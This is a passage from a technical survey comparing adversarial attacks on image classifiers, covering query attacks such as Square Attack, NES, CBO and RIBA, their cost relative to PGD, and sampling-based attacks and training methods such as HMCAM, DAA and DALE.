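High dimension slows SimBA almost as much as it slows NES. On a linear function whose gradient has roughly normal components along the chosen directions, the cosine between SimBA's perturbation and the gradient is about 0.8√(T/d) after T updates. At 1.5 queries per update, this is about 8% lower than for paired NES with the same number of queries, as long as the number of directions is small compared with d. Any large difference between the two in practice must therefore come from something else, such as the choice of directions, the step size or the curvature of the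 network's scores.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), makes much larger changes. Its L-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changed by +ε or −ε in every colour. In each iteration it picks a square at a random position and gives all the pixels in it the same change, again +ε or −ε for each colour. It keeps the new square only if the margin improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If they start at 5% of the area of a 224 × 224 image, their sides fall from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 iterations.

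This design uses two observations about image classifiers. Successful L-infinity perturbations usually change almost every value by the full budget, so the attack tries only such perturbations, apart from clipping at black and white. Many networks also slide small filters across the image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that this makes them sensitive to square patches. The L2 version must keep the total length of the perturbation fixed, so it removes the perturbation from one window and uses the freed budget to strengthen another.

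Averaging can shrink perturbations of this kind. If two particles use +ε and −ε at the same pixel, their equally weighted average leaves that pixel unchanged. Roith and colleagues found that consensus points computed from square patterns did not use the full budget unless α was large enough for the best particle to dominate. They suggest that this shrinkage may also explain why CBO struggles when the only adversarial examples lie at the edge of the budget.

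Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search can reach a point with an arbitrarily small gradient if f is smooth and the random changes have a large enough average component in every direction. The proof leaves out the projection onto the budget, and the square-shaped changes of the L-infinity attack do not directly satisfy its conditions. Like the theorem of Roith and colleagues, this result does not guarantee that the final point is an adversarial example.

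Particle swarms use several candidates but, unlike CBO, give each one a memory. In the standard algorithm, particle i has a velocity v_i and moves according to

v_i ← w v_i + c₁r₁(b − x_i) + c₂r₂(b_i − x_i)

x_i ← Π(x_i + v_i)

where b is the best position any particle has found, b_i is the best that particle i has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constant w controls how much of its old velocity a particle keeps, and c₁ and c₂ set the pull of the two best positions. CBO has no velocities and uses only the particles' current positions, so it can lose a good position that a swarm would remember.

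*They Might Not Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019) adapts particle swarms to adversarial attacks. Its version uses the velocity only to decide whether each pixel value goes up or down, and chooses the size of the change at random. It scores each particle by the drop in the network's confidence in the original label, minus a penalty for large perturbations. Mosli and colleagues chose particle swarms because they tend to find good solutions quickly, though they are slower to find the best one. That is acceptable for an attacker who needs only a positive margin.

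## Controlled comparisons on undefended classifiers: success and cost

An attack that estimates gradients from random samples should need many more passes through the network than one that computes them. Measuring the difference requires running both attacks on the same network and images, with the same perturbation budget, and counting their computation in the same unit. Few experiments on undefended classifiers do this. Papers that introduce query attacks mostly compare them with other query attacks, and often include a gradient attack only when testing networks trained to resist such attacks.

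### Queries, passes and rounds

Computing a gradient takes a backward pass in addition to the forward pass that a query takes. In training, the backward pass uses about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because each layer needs one set of derivatives for its inputs and another for its weights. At that rate, one PGD step uses as much compute as three queries, and 20 steps use as much as 60. An attacker needs only the derivatives for the inputs, so efficient code can reduce the compute for 20 steps to that of about 40 queries. The figure of 60 is the more cautious one for comparing PGD with sampling.

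PGD also tends to run for a fixed number of steps, while most query attacks stop as soon as the label changes. PGD's measured compute would be lower if it stopped at the same point.

Running time depends on how many queries can run in parallel, as well as on the total number. In the version of NES that Roith and colleagues tested, each step uses 50 noisy inputs and one more query to check whether the current image fools the network. A run of 1,786 queries, the median in one of their experiments, therefore has 35 steps. The 50 noisy inputs do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can evaluate them together. PGD and Square Attack have to take their steps in sequence, and each step of Square Attack depends on whether the last square helped.

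### Gradient attacks on comparable networks

Roith and colleagues did not run a gradient attack on their undefended networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with PGD only on defended networks. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) also compares its new query attack, RIBA, with PGD only on defended networks. The gradient results in the table therefore come from other studies of the same network designs: *PRBench* for PGD on CIFAR-10, and Rossolini for ImageNet. Each gradient counts as three passes, and query counts are averages over successful runs.

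| Data and network | Attack | L-infinity budget | Images fooled | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 100% | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RIBA | 8/255 | 100% | 107 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 8/255 | 100% | 147 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SimBA | 8/255 | 99.8% | 233 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM | 4/255 | 92.9% | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD, 5 steps | 4/255 | 99.9% | 15 |
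| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.05 | 100% | 73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CBO | 0.05 | 99.9% | 250 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | NES | 0.05 | 99.8% | 1,044 |

The studies used different images, and networks of the same design may have had different weights, so only large differences between results are meaningful. On CIFAR-10, the query attacks took roughly two to four times as much computation as 20 steps of PGD. On ImageNet, Square Attack took about five times as much as five steps of PGD, even though its perturbation budget was more than three times as large.

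The success of query attacks depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In *BlackboxBench*, no score-based attack fooled the network on more than 31% of images at a budget of 1/255. At 32/255, all of them except NES succeeded on every image. An undefended network is therefore fairly easy to attack at a budget of 0.05, or almost 13/255.

*BlackboxBench* also provides an indirect gradient baseline. Its transfer tests cover 12 ImageNet networks at a budget of 0.03, and some of them use the target network itself to supply the gradients, which is an ordinary white-box attack. This attack was effective against all 12 networks, including ConvNeXt and vision transformer models, which were among the hardest to fool in the benchmark's query tests. Their resistance to query attacks means that an attacker who sees only scores needs more queries, but it is not evidence that adversarial examples are rare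 or far from the original inputs.

The benchmark's one direct comparison of PGD and NES plots their paths towards a target class for a few images on the same ResNet-50. NES follows a smooth curve, while PGD doubles back near the decision boundary. The plots reduce about 150,000 dimensions to two and include no success rates, so they provide little evidence of how much more efficient an exact gradient makes an attack.

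### NES and CBO on the same tasks

Roith and colleagues compared NES and CBO on three tasks, all with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The first was a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with 95.3% accuracy, in which the attacks could change every pixel separately. The other two were an untargeted and a targeted attack on three ImageNet networks, in which both methods searched for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarged it. The untargeted test used 10,000 randomly chosen images. Each method could make up to 100,000 queries per image in the targeted ImageNet task and 10,000 in the other two.

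| Task and network | NES failures | CBO failures | NES queries, average (median) | CBO queries, average (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 targeted, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 1,823 (1,786) | 494 (310) |
| ImageNet untargeted, Inception-v3 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1,388 (1,072) | 417 (120) |
| ImageNet untargeted, ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,044 (715) | 250 (70) |
| ImageNet untargeted, VGG-16 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 729 (154) | 140 (10) |
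| ImageNet targeted, Inception-v3 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 10,164 (7,651) | 14,478 (7,800) |
| ImageNet targeted, ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5,931 (5,305) | 6,321 (3,730) |
| ImageNet targeted, VGG-16 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4,662 (4,234) | 3,591 (2,239) |

CBO used about a quarter as many queries as NES on CIFAR-10, and less than a third as many in the untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Part of this advantage comes from where the attacks start. NES starts at the clean image, so it cannot succeed before its first step, which takes 51 queries. CBO starts with 50 particles scattered over the perturbation budget and evaluates ten at a time. Its median of ten queries on VGG-16 suggests that for at least half the images, one of the first ten particles fooled the network. CBO had not yet moved any particles, so on these images it was only sampling coarse random noise.

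Lucky starts are much less likely in a targeted attack, where a perturbation has to produce one particular class. CBO's advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to come mostly from using fewer queries per step. It averaged 49 steps of ten queries each, compared with about 36 steps of 51 for NES. The experiments do not include a version of NES with ten samples per step, which would show how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to the settings.

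The targeted results on ImageNet are mixed. Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO performs worst of the methods they tested in such harder settings, but their results clearly support this only for Inception-v3, where CBO failed about twice as often as NES and used 42% more queries on average. On VGG-16, CBO failed slightly more often than NES but used 23% fewer queries on average, and its median was 47% lower. On ResNet-50, its average was 7% higher than that of NES and its median 30% lower, and it failed less often than consensus hopping (0.9% compared with 1.4%).

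These averages and medians fit the distribution of query counts that Roith and colleagues show for Inception-v3. CBO finishes quickly more often than NES, but takes much longer on hard images. It is better suited to an attacker who can choose among many images than to one who has to succeed on a particular image.

Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), an older evolution strategy that learns the shape of its noise as it searches, did better than both on the hardest task, the targeted attack on Inception-v3. It never failed and averaged 6,662 queries, according to results from an earlier paper that Roith and colleagues include for comparison. A simpler version, which adjusts the noise separately for each coordinate, averaged 840 queries on CIFAR-10, less than half as many as NES but more than CBO.

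### When averages mislead

Most papers average the number of queries over successful runs only. This favours attacks that fail on hard images, because those images are left out of the average.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on Inception-v3 with an L2 budget of 5. Square Attack failed on 7.1% of the images and SimBA on 35.5%. On the images that these two attacks and a third one all fooled, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. Square Attack's overall average was higher, at 1,100 queries to SimBA's 651, because it also fooled harder images, on which it must have averaged more than 2,000 queries.

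Comparing attacks only on images that all of them fooled removes this bias, but it also ignores the extra successes of the stronger attack. Another method is to count failed runs at their full cost. If an attack succeeds on a share s of images, averages A queries when it succeeds, and stops after Q queries when it fails, its average over all runs is

sA + (1 − s)Q

Dividing this by s gives the number of queries per adversarial example found:

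A + Q(1 − s)/s

The difference can be large. In one experiment, Roith and colleagues restricted the search to low-frequency waves, with an L2 budget of 3 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They also tested a version of CBO whose noise changes one frequency at a time. These are the results for Inception-v3:

| Attack | Success | Average over successful runs | Average over all runs | Queries per success |
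|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7% | 3,418 | 5,443 | 7,900 |
| CBO | 19.6% | 1,175 | 8,243 | 42,100 |
| CBO, one frequency at a time | 59.1% | 1,223 | 4,757 | 8,000 |

Standard CBO needs over five times as many queries per success as NES, although its successful runs average just over a third as many queries. *BlackboxBench* compares networks by dividing the average over successful runs by the success rate, which only partly accounts for failed runs. That ratio would be about 5,000 queries for NES and 6,000 for CBO.

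Roith and colleagues recommend the average over all runs when success rates differ a lot, yet they describe the modified CBO as worse than NES. The modified CBO is better on all three networks by that average and worse on all three by success rate. The two methods need similar numbers of queries per success, with about 4,000 for the modified CBO and 3,600 for NES on ResNet-50, and about 2,700 for both on VGG-16. This result also depends on the query limit, since each failure would use more queries if the limit were higher. On Inception-v3, the modified CBO's perturbations averaged 3.1 in length, slightly above the stated budget, so that comparison is not quite equal.

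SimBA is hard to include in the same comparison because it does not keep to a fixed L2 budget. Guo and colleagues reported 97.8% success with an average perturbation of 3.1. When Roith and colleagues ran the published code, it succeeded on 86.9% of images with an average perturbation of 4.6. They suggest the two tests may have used different images.

Plotting success rate against number of queries avoids most of these problems, because the curve shows which attack succeeds more often at each query limit.

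### What the search space contributes

Query attacks differ in which perturbations they can try and in how they choose among them. Andriushchenko and colleagues separated the two by keeping Square Attack's random search and varying only its proposals and starting point. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, every version fooled a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested.

| Pixels changed together | Direction of change | Starting point | Average queries | Median queries |
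|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Separate for each value | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | Separate for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

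Changing the proposals from scattered pixels to uniform squares cut the average from 401 to 73, with the same rule for accepting changes. The stripes mainly help with easy images, since they more than halve the median for squares but lower the average by only a fifth.

Even the version of random search with scattered pixels and a random start used fewer than half as many queries as NES on a ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget. It did so even though its perturbations had no spatial pattern and NES had the advantage of searching at low resolution. A likely reason is that random search changes almost every value by the full budget from the first query, whereas NES builds up its perturbation from zero.

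Restricting the search to such extreme changes does not always help. Roith and colleagues list earlier results for two versions of the simpler CMA, one free to choose any change within the budget and one limited to +0.05 or −0.05. On Inception-v3, the limit reduced the median number of queries from 189 to 20 and the average from 533 to 424. On ResNet-50, it reduced the median from 95 to 20 but raised the average from 263 to 417.

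Roith and colleagues tried to give NES and CBO the advantage of square perturbations in two ways. They first described a perturbation by the sizes and positions of 50 squares with fixed colours, and had the attacks adjust these 150 numbers. For CBO, they also tried making each particle a whole image and using randomly placed squares as its noise. The table shows failure rates, with the average number of queries over successful runs in brackets.

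| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 50 adjustable squares | 29.6% (3,267) | 17.2% (2,700) | 14.9% (2,035) |
| CBO, 50 adjustable squares | 20.9% (380) | 9.5% (293) | 4.5% (182) |
| CBO, squares as noise | 1.2% (227) | 0.0% (96) | 0.0% (40) |
| Square Attack | 0.3% (197) | 0.0% (73) | 0.0% (31) |

With squares as noise, CBO failed about as rarely as it did with low-resolution perturbations, but it needed far fewer queries. Square Attack, which keeps only one candidate and never computes a consensus point, still used 13% to 24% fewer queries than CBO on average. In a test on 50 images, however, CBO needed fewer queries when its particles drifted towards the consensus point than when they searched independently.

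The choice of sampler therefore makes a modest difference when two attacks propose similar changes. The 3.3-fold gap between NES and CBO in the untargeted attack on Inception-v3 is larger, but it also reflects differences in starting point and queries per step.

### Changing only a few pixels

The difference between samplers is larger when an attack may change only one pixel, by any amount. The attacks cannot find an adversarial example of this kind for most images. Roith and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries for Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and 40,000 for AlexNet, an older network.

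| Attack | Inception-v3 success | VGG-16 success | AlexNet success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| CBO | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Single candidate with Cauchy noise | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Differential evolution creates new candidates by combining the differences between existing ones. The last method perturbs one candidate with Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces very large jumps, and keeps the result if it is better. On Inception-v3, this method averaged 32 queries when it succeeded, compared with 1,131 for CBO, but it found little more than half as many adversarial examples.

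NES is poorly suited to this task. The attack represents the pixel's position as two numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds them to a location in the image. With NES's usual noise of σ = 0.001, a typical sample moves the position by about a fifth of a pixel in a 224 × 224 image. Most samples therefore land on the same pixel, so their scores don't indicate where else to look. CBO and differential evolution start with candidates spread across the image and can compare distant positions.

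An attacker with the weights can use derivatives to choose the pixels. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) do this in *Stochastic Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, which combines derivatives with random changes to a few pixels. If the noise added to pixel i is always positive, with size σ|ξ| for a standard normal ξ, the expected change in a class probability p is approximately

σ√(2/π) · ∂p/∂x_i

The pixel with the greatest expected effect is then the one with the largest derivative. If the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the derivative's contribution averages to zero, leaving only the effect of curvature. On ImageNet, one of these attacks changed fewer pixels than SparseFool, a gradient-based attack, and ran faster. Since both attacks use derivatives, this result shows that randomness can improve a gradient attack, but it doesn't show that sampling can replace the gradient.

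### Recent query attacks

*BlackboxBench* compares 29 query attacks, 16 that use scores and 13 that use only labels. Its main tests on ImageNet use 1,000 images, one per class, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 or an L2 budget of 3. Query counts vary widely between images, and the images that take the most queries tend to be far from the decision boundary. The averages are still stable enough that the ranking of the attacks stayed the same in five random selections of 1,000 images.

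The best score-based attacks in the benchmark, led by MCG, combine queries with information from a substitute network. Square Attack was the best of those that rely on random search alone. Among attacks that estimate the gradient from queries alone, SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, reached a high success rate with few queries.

NES fooled the network on only 79% of images at a budget of 32/255, while Roith and colleagues reported 99.8% on a ResNet-50 at less than half that budget. Their low-resolution search and different scaling of the gradient estimate may explain much of the difference. A new attack that beats NES in a comparison may therefore have beaten only a weak version of it.

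RIBA, a recent attack by Krone and colleagues, needs no substitute network. Like NATTACK, it searches for a distribution of perturbations, but it learns the spread of the noise as well as the mean. It stores every perturbation it has tried with its score, and trains a very small network, called the critic, to predict the score from the perturbation. It then uses the critic's gradient to adjust the distribution. This lets it reuse each query many times, whereas NES discards its queries after each step.

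| Data and network | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 99.8%; 233 (116) | 100%; 147 (67) | 100%; 107 (50) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, 0.05 | 84.8%; 1,567 (1,021) | 99.6%; 221 (31) | 99.2%; 239 (66) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 0.05 | 80.4%; 1,154 (690) | 99.9%; 204 (102) | 100%; 311 (79) |

Each entry gives the success rate, then the average number of queries, with the median in brackets. RIBA is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-10, where Krone and colleagues also tuned its settings on the same type of network. They ran the other attacks with their designers' suggested settings. On the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, RIBA's average is 52% higher than Square Attack's, though its median, which they emphasise, is lower.

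The loss function matters as much as the sampler. RIBA maximises the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class. Without the logarithms, it needed 579 queries on average instead of 107. When two attacks use different losses, a difference in their results may therefore come from the loss rather than the sampler.

RIBA's low query count also leaves out a lot of computation. After each query on CIFAR-10, it updates its distribution 120 times, using 650 sampled perturbations each time. The critic has 3,072 inputs and six hidden units, so its forward passes alone take about 1.4 billion multiplications per query. A typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 needs about 0.56 billion to classify an image. The extra computation is worthwhile for an attacker who pays for each query, but not for a tester who has the weights and could run PGD.

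Krone and colleagues can also send RIBA's queries in batches. With eight perturbations per batch, RIBA needed 24 batches on average, or about 190 queries, compared with 107 queries sent one at a time. They call batching unique to RIBA, but NES and CBO also evaluate several perturbations before each update.

They argue that RIBA is better than Square Attack on difficult images. For the hardest 5% of images on Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779. If these averages leave out failed runs, as their other query counts do, RIBA's advantage may largely disappear. RIBA failed on 0.8% of the 1,000 images and Square Attack on 0.4%. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would then raise both averages for these 50 hardest images to at least about 3,300.

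## Samplers that use the gradient

PGD fools an ordinary classifier on almost every image in a few dozen passes. Some attacks with the same white-box access add randomness to the gradient, aiming to sample inputs from a probability distribution that favours adversarial examples instead of climbing towards a single one. Sampling could produce more varied errors or help the search escape poor local maxima.

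### The adversarial distribution

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, define such a distribution for an original image x₀ and a target class t:

p(x) ∝ exp(−c L(x, t)) · exp(−D(x, x₀))

The first factor is large where the classifier gives class t a high probability, and the second is large close to the original image. If D is a squared Euclidean distance, the second factor is a Gaussian centred on the original. If D is zero within the perturbation budget and infinite outside it, the second factor is uniform within the budget. The constant c sets how much misclassification counts relative to distance.

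Suppose D = ‖x − x₀‖²/(2s²) and the loss is linear near the image, falling at rate G along a unit direction v. The distribution is then Gaussian with standard deviation s, centred at a distance cs²G from the image along v, so each sample is a gradient step plus zero-mean Gaussian noise. Rossolini's biased noise has the same form, with κ = csG, so the noise is larger than the gradient step unless csG exceeds √d.

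### Langevin sampling

The Langevin method draws from this distribution by following a noisy path. Let E(x) = c L(x, t) + D(x, x₀). Each update is a gradient step plus scaled noise:

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here η is the step size, ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and T is the temperature. If the steps are small and the chain runs long enough, its positions follow a density proportional to exp(−E(x)/T), which is the adversarial distribution when T = 1. As T falls to zero, the noise disappears and the update becomes ordinary gradient descent on E. In an untargeted attack, E contains −c L(x, y) for the true class y, so the same step increases the loss.

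The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows the whole range. Its margin is M = −0.15 + 2u + v − 20v², and each pixel may change by at most 0.10. With a density proportional to exp(M/T) inside this budget, the share of draws that the classifier gets wrong depends on the temperature:

| Temperature T | Share of draws misclassified |
|---|---|
| Infinite (uniform noise) | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
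| 0.05 | 53% |
| 0.02 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

At T = 0.02 with η = 0.02, the noise added to each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.028. The first gradient step from the clean image is (0.04, 0.02). If the random numbers are −0.5 and 1.2, the pixels change by (0.026, 0.054), and the margin is −0.10. The gradient now lowers the second pixel, and random numbers of 0.9 and −0.3 bring the total change to (0.091, 0.022). The margin there is +0.045, so the attack succeeds.

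*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses the same distribution and relies on the convergence of Langevin dynamics to justify it. That convergence result applies to long runs with the right amount of noise, and the published settings often provide neither. In one MNIST experiment, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik turned digits into 1s with a weight of 0.001 on the distance and 0.01 on the loss. For pixels between 0 and 1, these weights make the density almost flat. Even if D is the squared distance, the distance term alone would make an image that differs from the original by the full range in every pixel still about half as likely as the original. A true sample would therefore look like static. The images in the experiment showed traces of both digits, which suggests that the chain ran at a much lower temperature than the formula implies.

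### HMCAM: momentum, trajectory and acceptance

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes longer moves than the Langevin method. It treats the input as the position of a sliding puck and gives it a momentum v. The total energy is H(x, v) = U(x) + K(v), where U is the negative logarithm of the target density and K is the kinetic energy. Each move has three stages:

1. Draw a new random momentum.
2. Follow a trajectory of several steps, in which the momentum moves the input and the gradient of U changes the momentum.
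3. Accept the end point with probability min{1, exp(H_start − H_end)}, or else stay at the starting point.

An exact trajectory would keep H constant, so the final Metropolis-Hastings check only corrects for error from the finite step size. The random momentum sends the chain in different directions.

*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* presents an attack called HMCAM that changes all three stages. HMCAM starts each trajectory with zero momentum and builds it up as a running average of gradients, with 95% of the weight on past gradients. Each step moves every pixel according to the sign of its momentum, by an amount that shrinks where past gradients were large, and then projects the image back into the budget. After 50 steps, HMCAM applies an acceptance rule. The published algorithm reverses the sign of the exponent in this rule, and its U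 is the classification loss, which the attack is meant to raise. It therefore accepts every trajectory that ends with a higher loss than it started with.

HMCAM as published starts with zero momentum, adds no noise and accepts almost every proposal, so it is almost a deterministic optimiser. Two runs from the same image should normally give the same sequence of adversarial examples.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. HMCAM ran two trajectories of 50 steps, and the other attacks ran 100 steps, so all used about 100 gradients per image. The table averages results over four ordinary networks and over the 12 ways of transferring examples between them.

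| Attack | White-box success | Success after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.7% | 52.7% |
| PGD with momentum | 94.6% | 57.2% |
| HMCAM, one trajectory of 100 steps | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| HMCAM, two trajectories of 50 steps | 96.5% | 60.4% |

HMCAM beat PGD by 7.7 percentage points in transfer attacks, but momentum and adaptive steps account for 6.5 of those points. The second trajectory, the only part that resembles sampling, added the other 1.2. Its only clear benefit was on VGG16, where it raised white-box success from 86.8% to 93.3%, possibly because restarting the momentum helped the search escape a poor local maximum.

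HMCAM's advantage is largest when the attack has few steps. In targeted attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, with a budget of 16/255, HMCAM succeeded on 17.3% of images after ten steps and PGD on 5.5%. After 100 steps, HMCAM succeeded on 35.1% and PGD on 31.0%.

The evidence on diversity is limited. One figure projects 500 adversarial examples for a single image into two dimensions and compares them with the results of 500 PGD restarts, but it gives no numerical measure. In an indirect test, networks trained on HMCAM examples made from only 50 images were about as robust as networks trained on examples that other attacks had made from up to 100 times as many images. However, the test kept the total at 100 gradient steps per image, so a run that produced 100 examples took one step for each, and those examples were successive points on one path.

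### DAA: particles that repel each other

The distributionally adversarial attack (DAA), which Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, introduced, moves many inputs together. Its particles are different test images in the same batch, not several copies of one image. One of its two versions replaces the gradient in PGD with

∇L(x_i) + (c/m) Σ_j [K(x_i, x_j) ∇L(x_j) + (2/h)(x_i − x_j) K(x_i, x_j)]

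where m is the number of images and K(x_i, x_j) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/h) measures how close two of them are. The first term in the sum lets each image borrow gradients from similar images, and the second pushes similar images apart. The attack then takes the sign and projects as usual. If c = 0 or the batch contains a single image, DAA reduces to PGD.

The images affect each other weakly. Zheng and colleagues set h so that K = 1/m for two images at the median distance. Their best MNIST result used 200 images and c = 1.1, so c/m was 0.0055, and half of the pairs had a K below 0.005. Gradients from other images and repulsion can therefore change the sign of a step mainly at pixels where the image's own gradient is close to zero.

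This was still enough to improve on PGD against some adversarially trained networks. A single run of DAA reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for PGD. With 50 random restarts of 200 steps each, or 10,000 gradients per image, DAA reduced it to 88.79% and PGD to 89.49%, so restarts removed about two thirds of the difference. The gap was larger on Fashion MNIST, where accuracy after ten restarts was 65.7% with DAA and 68.5% with PGD. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks were almost equal, at 44.98% for DAA and 45.09% for PGD after one run of 100 steps.

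DAA took first place on the public leaderboards for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and Zheng and colleagues called it the only attack of its kind that could outperform PGD. In the HMCAM experiments on ImageNet two years later, however, DAA did worse than PGD on all three adversarially trained networks, after both 10 and 100 steps. On one of these networks, DAA succeeded on 27.3% of images after 100 steps, compared with 31.0% for PGD.

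DAA also gives little information about the variety of errors around any one image, because it uses only one particle per image. An attack designed to find varied errors would need to repel copies of the same image from one another.

### Sampled adversaries in training

Adversarial training normally looks for the worst perturbation of each training image. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, prove that training against the worst distribution of perturbations is an equivalent problem. They also derive a form for this distribution, up to two constants:

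λ(δ) = max{0, (ℓ(x + δ) − μ) / γ}

where ℓ is the loss. Only perturbations with a loss above the cut-off μ receive any weight. As γ shrinks, the distribution narrows to the worst perturbations alone.

The right μ and γ are unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues set μ to zero and sample in proportion to the loss. Their method, DALE, uses the update

δ ← Π[δ + η · sign(∇ log ℓ(x + δ) + √(2ηT) ξ)]

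with noise ξ from a Laplace distribution. Without noise this is exactly PGD, because the logarithm does not change the gradient's sign. (The paper's pseudocode omits the sign function, which brings the update closer to the standard Langevin form.)

Sampling perturbations with density proportional to the loss gives a very weak attack. Suppose one random perturbation in 67 million causes an error, as for a flat CIFAR-10 decision boundary at a tenth of the noise length. If the loss is 1,000 times higher on errors than elsewhere, an exact sample from this density would cause an error only about once in 67,000 draws. The network would effectively train on random noise, which gives almost no protection against PGD. DALE can produce strong attacks only if T is well below 1, which sharpens the density to ℓ^(1/T), or if the chain stops while the loss is still rising.

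DALE also limits the average loss on clean images and raises their weight in training whenever the loss exceeds that limit. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 50.1% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% after PGD training. With a fixed weight on clean images, accuracy under PGD ranged from 45.7% to 49.5%. The main comparison does not include PGD training with the same adjustable weight, so it cannot separate the benefit of sampling from that of the limit on clean loss.

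Ding, Jin, Latz and Liu, in *How to Beat a Bayesian Adversary* (2025), study an adversary that draws perturbations within the budget with a density proportional to exp(γℓ), where γ is now an inverse temperature. At γ = 0 this is uniform noise, and as γ grows it approaches the worst case. The distribution changes whenever the network's weights θ change, so the gradient of the average loss has two parts:

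E[∇_θ ℓ] + γ Cov(ℓ, ∇_θ ℓ)

The covariance gives extra influence to perturbations with a high loss. The training method, Abram, estimates these averages from a set of particles that follow Langevin dynamics while gradient descent updates the weights. Ding and colleagues show that the system approaches a limiting process as the number of particles grows. They also give conditions under which that process finds the best weights, but deep networks are unlikely to meet such conditions in general.

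The HMCAM paper also introduces a training method, contrastive adversarial training (CAT). It saves time by continuing each chain for a few steps after a weight update instead of restarting it. On ImageNet, CAT took a third as long as PGD training. Accuracy under attack was less than one percentage point lower, but clean accuracy fell by almost five points.

The most recent method, from Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aims at robustness to noise. The theory behind it, known as PAT, bounds the failure probability under a noise distribution by

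average loss under the noise / lowest loss of any misclassified input

A misclassified input gives its true class a probability of at most one half, so the denominator of the bound is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most about 10%. Minimising this bound is the same as ordinary training on random noise. PAT instead samples from the adversarial distribution and corrects for this with weights proportional to exp(−0.42 ℓ), which would recover the average over random noise.

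In practice, the researchers replace 0.42 with 0.001 to keep the weights from concentrating on the easiest images. At 0.001, a difference of 10 in the loss changes an image's weight by only 1%, so PAT is very close to unweighted adversarial training. The researchers credit the weights with raising accuracy under strong noise from 63.98% to 67.12% on one CIFAR-100 network, but such small weight differences seem unlikely to have this effect. The results have no error bars, so variation between training runs may explain the gain.

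The table compares the three methods that report results against PGD training on CIFAR-10. All figures under attack are for 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Method and network | Clean accuracy: PGD training | Clean accuracy: sampled adversary | Under attack: PGD training | Under attack: sampled adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALE, ResNet-18 | 83.8% | 82.1–86.0% | 48.1% | 48.4–51.7% |
| CAT, Preact-ResNet-18 | 85.0% | 81.5% | 41.6% | 49.4% |
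| CAT, Wide ResNet-34 | 87.1% | 85.4% | 48.4% | 53.3% |
| PAT, ResNet-18 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 45.8% | 32.5% |
| PAT, WRN-50-2 | 76.5% | 78.3% | 46.5% | 31.9% |

These results do not show that sampled adversaries train more robust networks than PGD. The PGD baselines for networks of roughly the same size range from 41.6% to 48.1%, and *PRBench* reported 49.46% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18. CAT's gain of almost eight points on the smaller network only brings it to that level. The main results also rely on PGD and closely related attacks, and a gain of a few points under PGD could disappear under a different gradient attack, as the CVaR network's accuracy did in *PRBench*.

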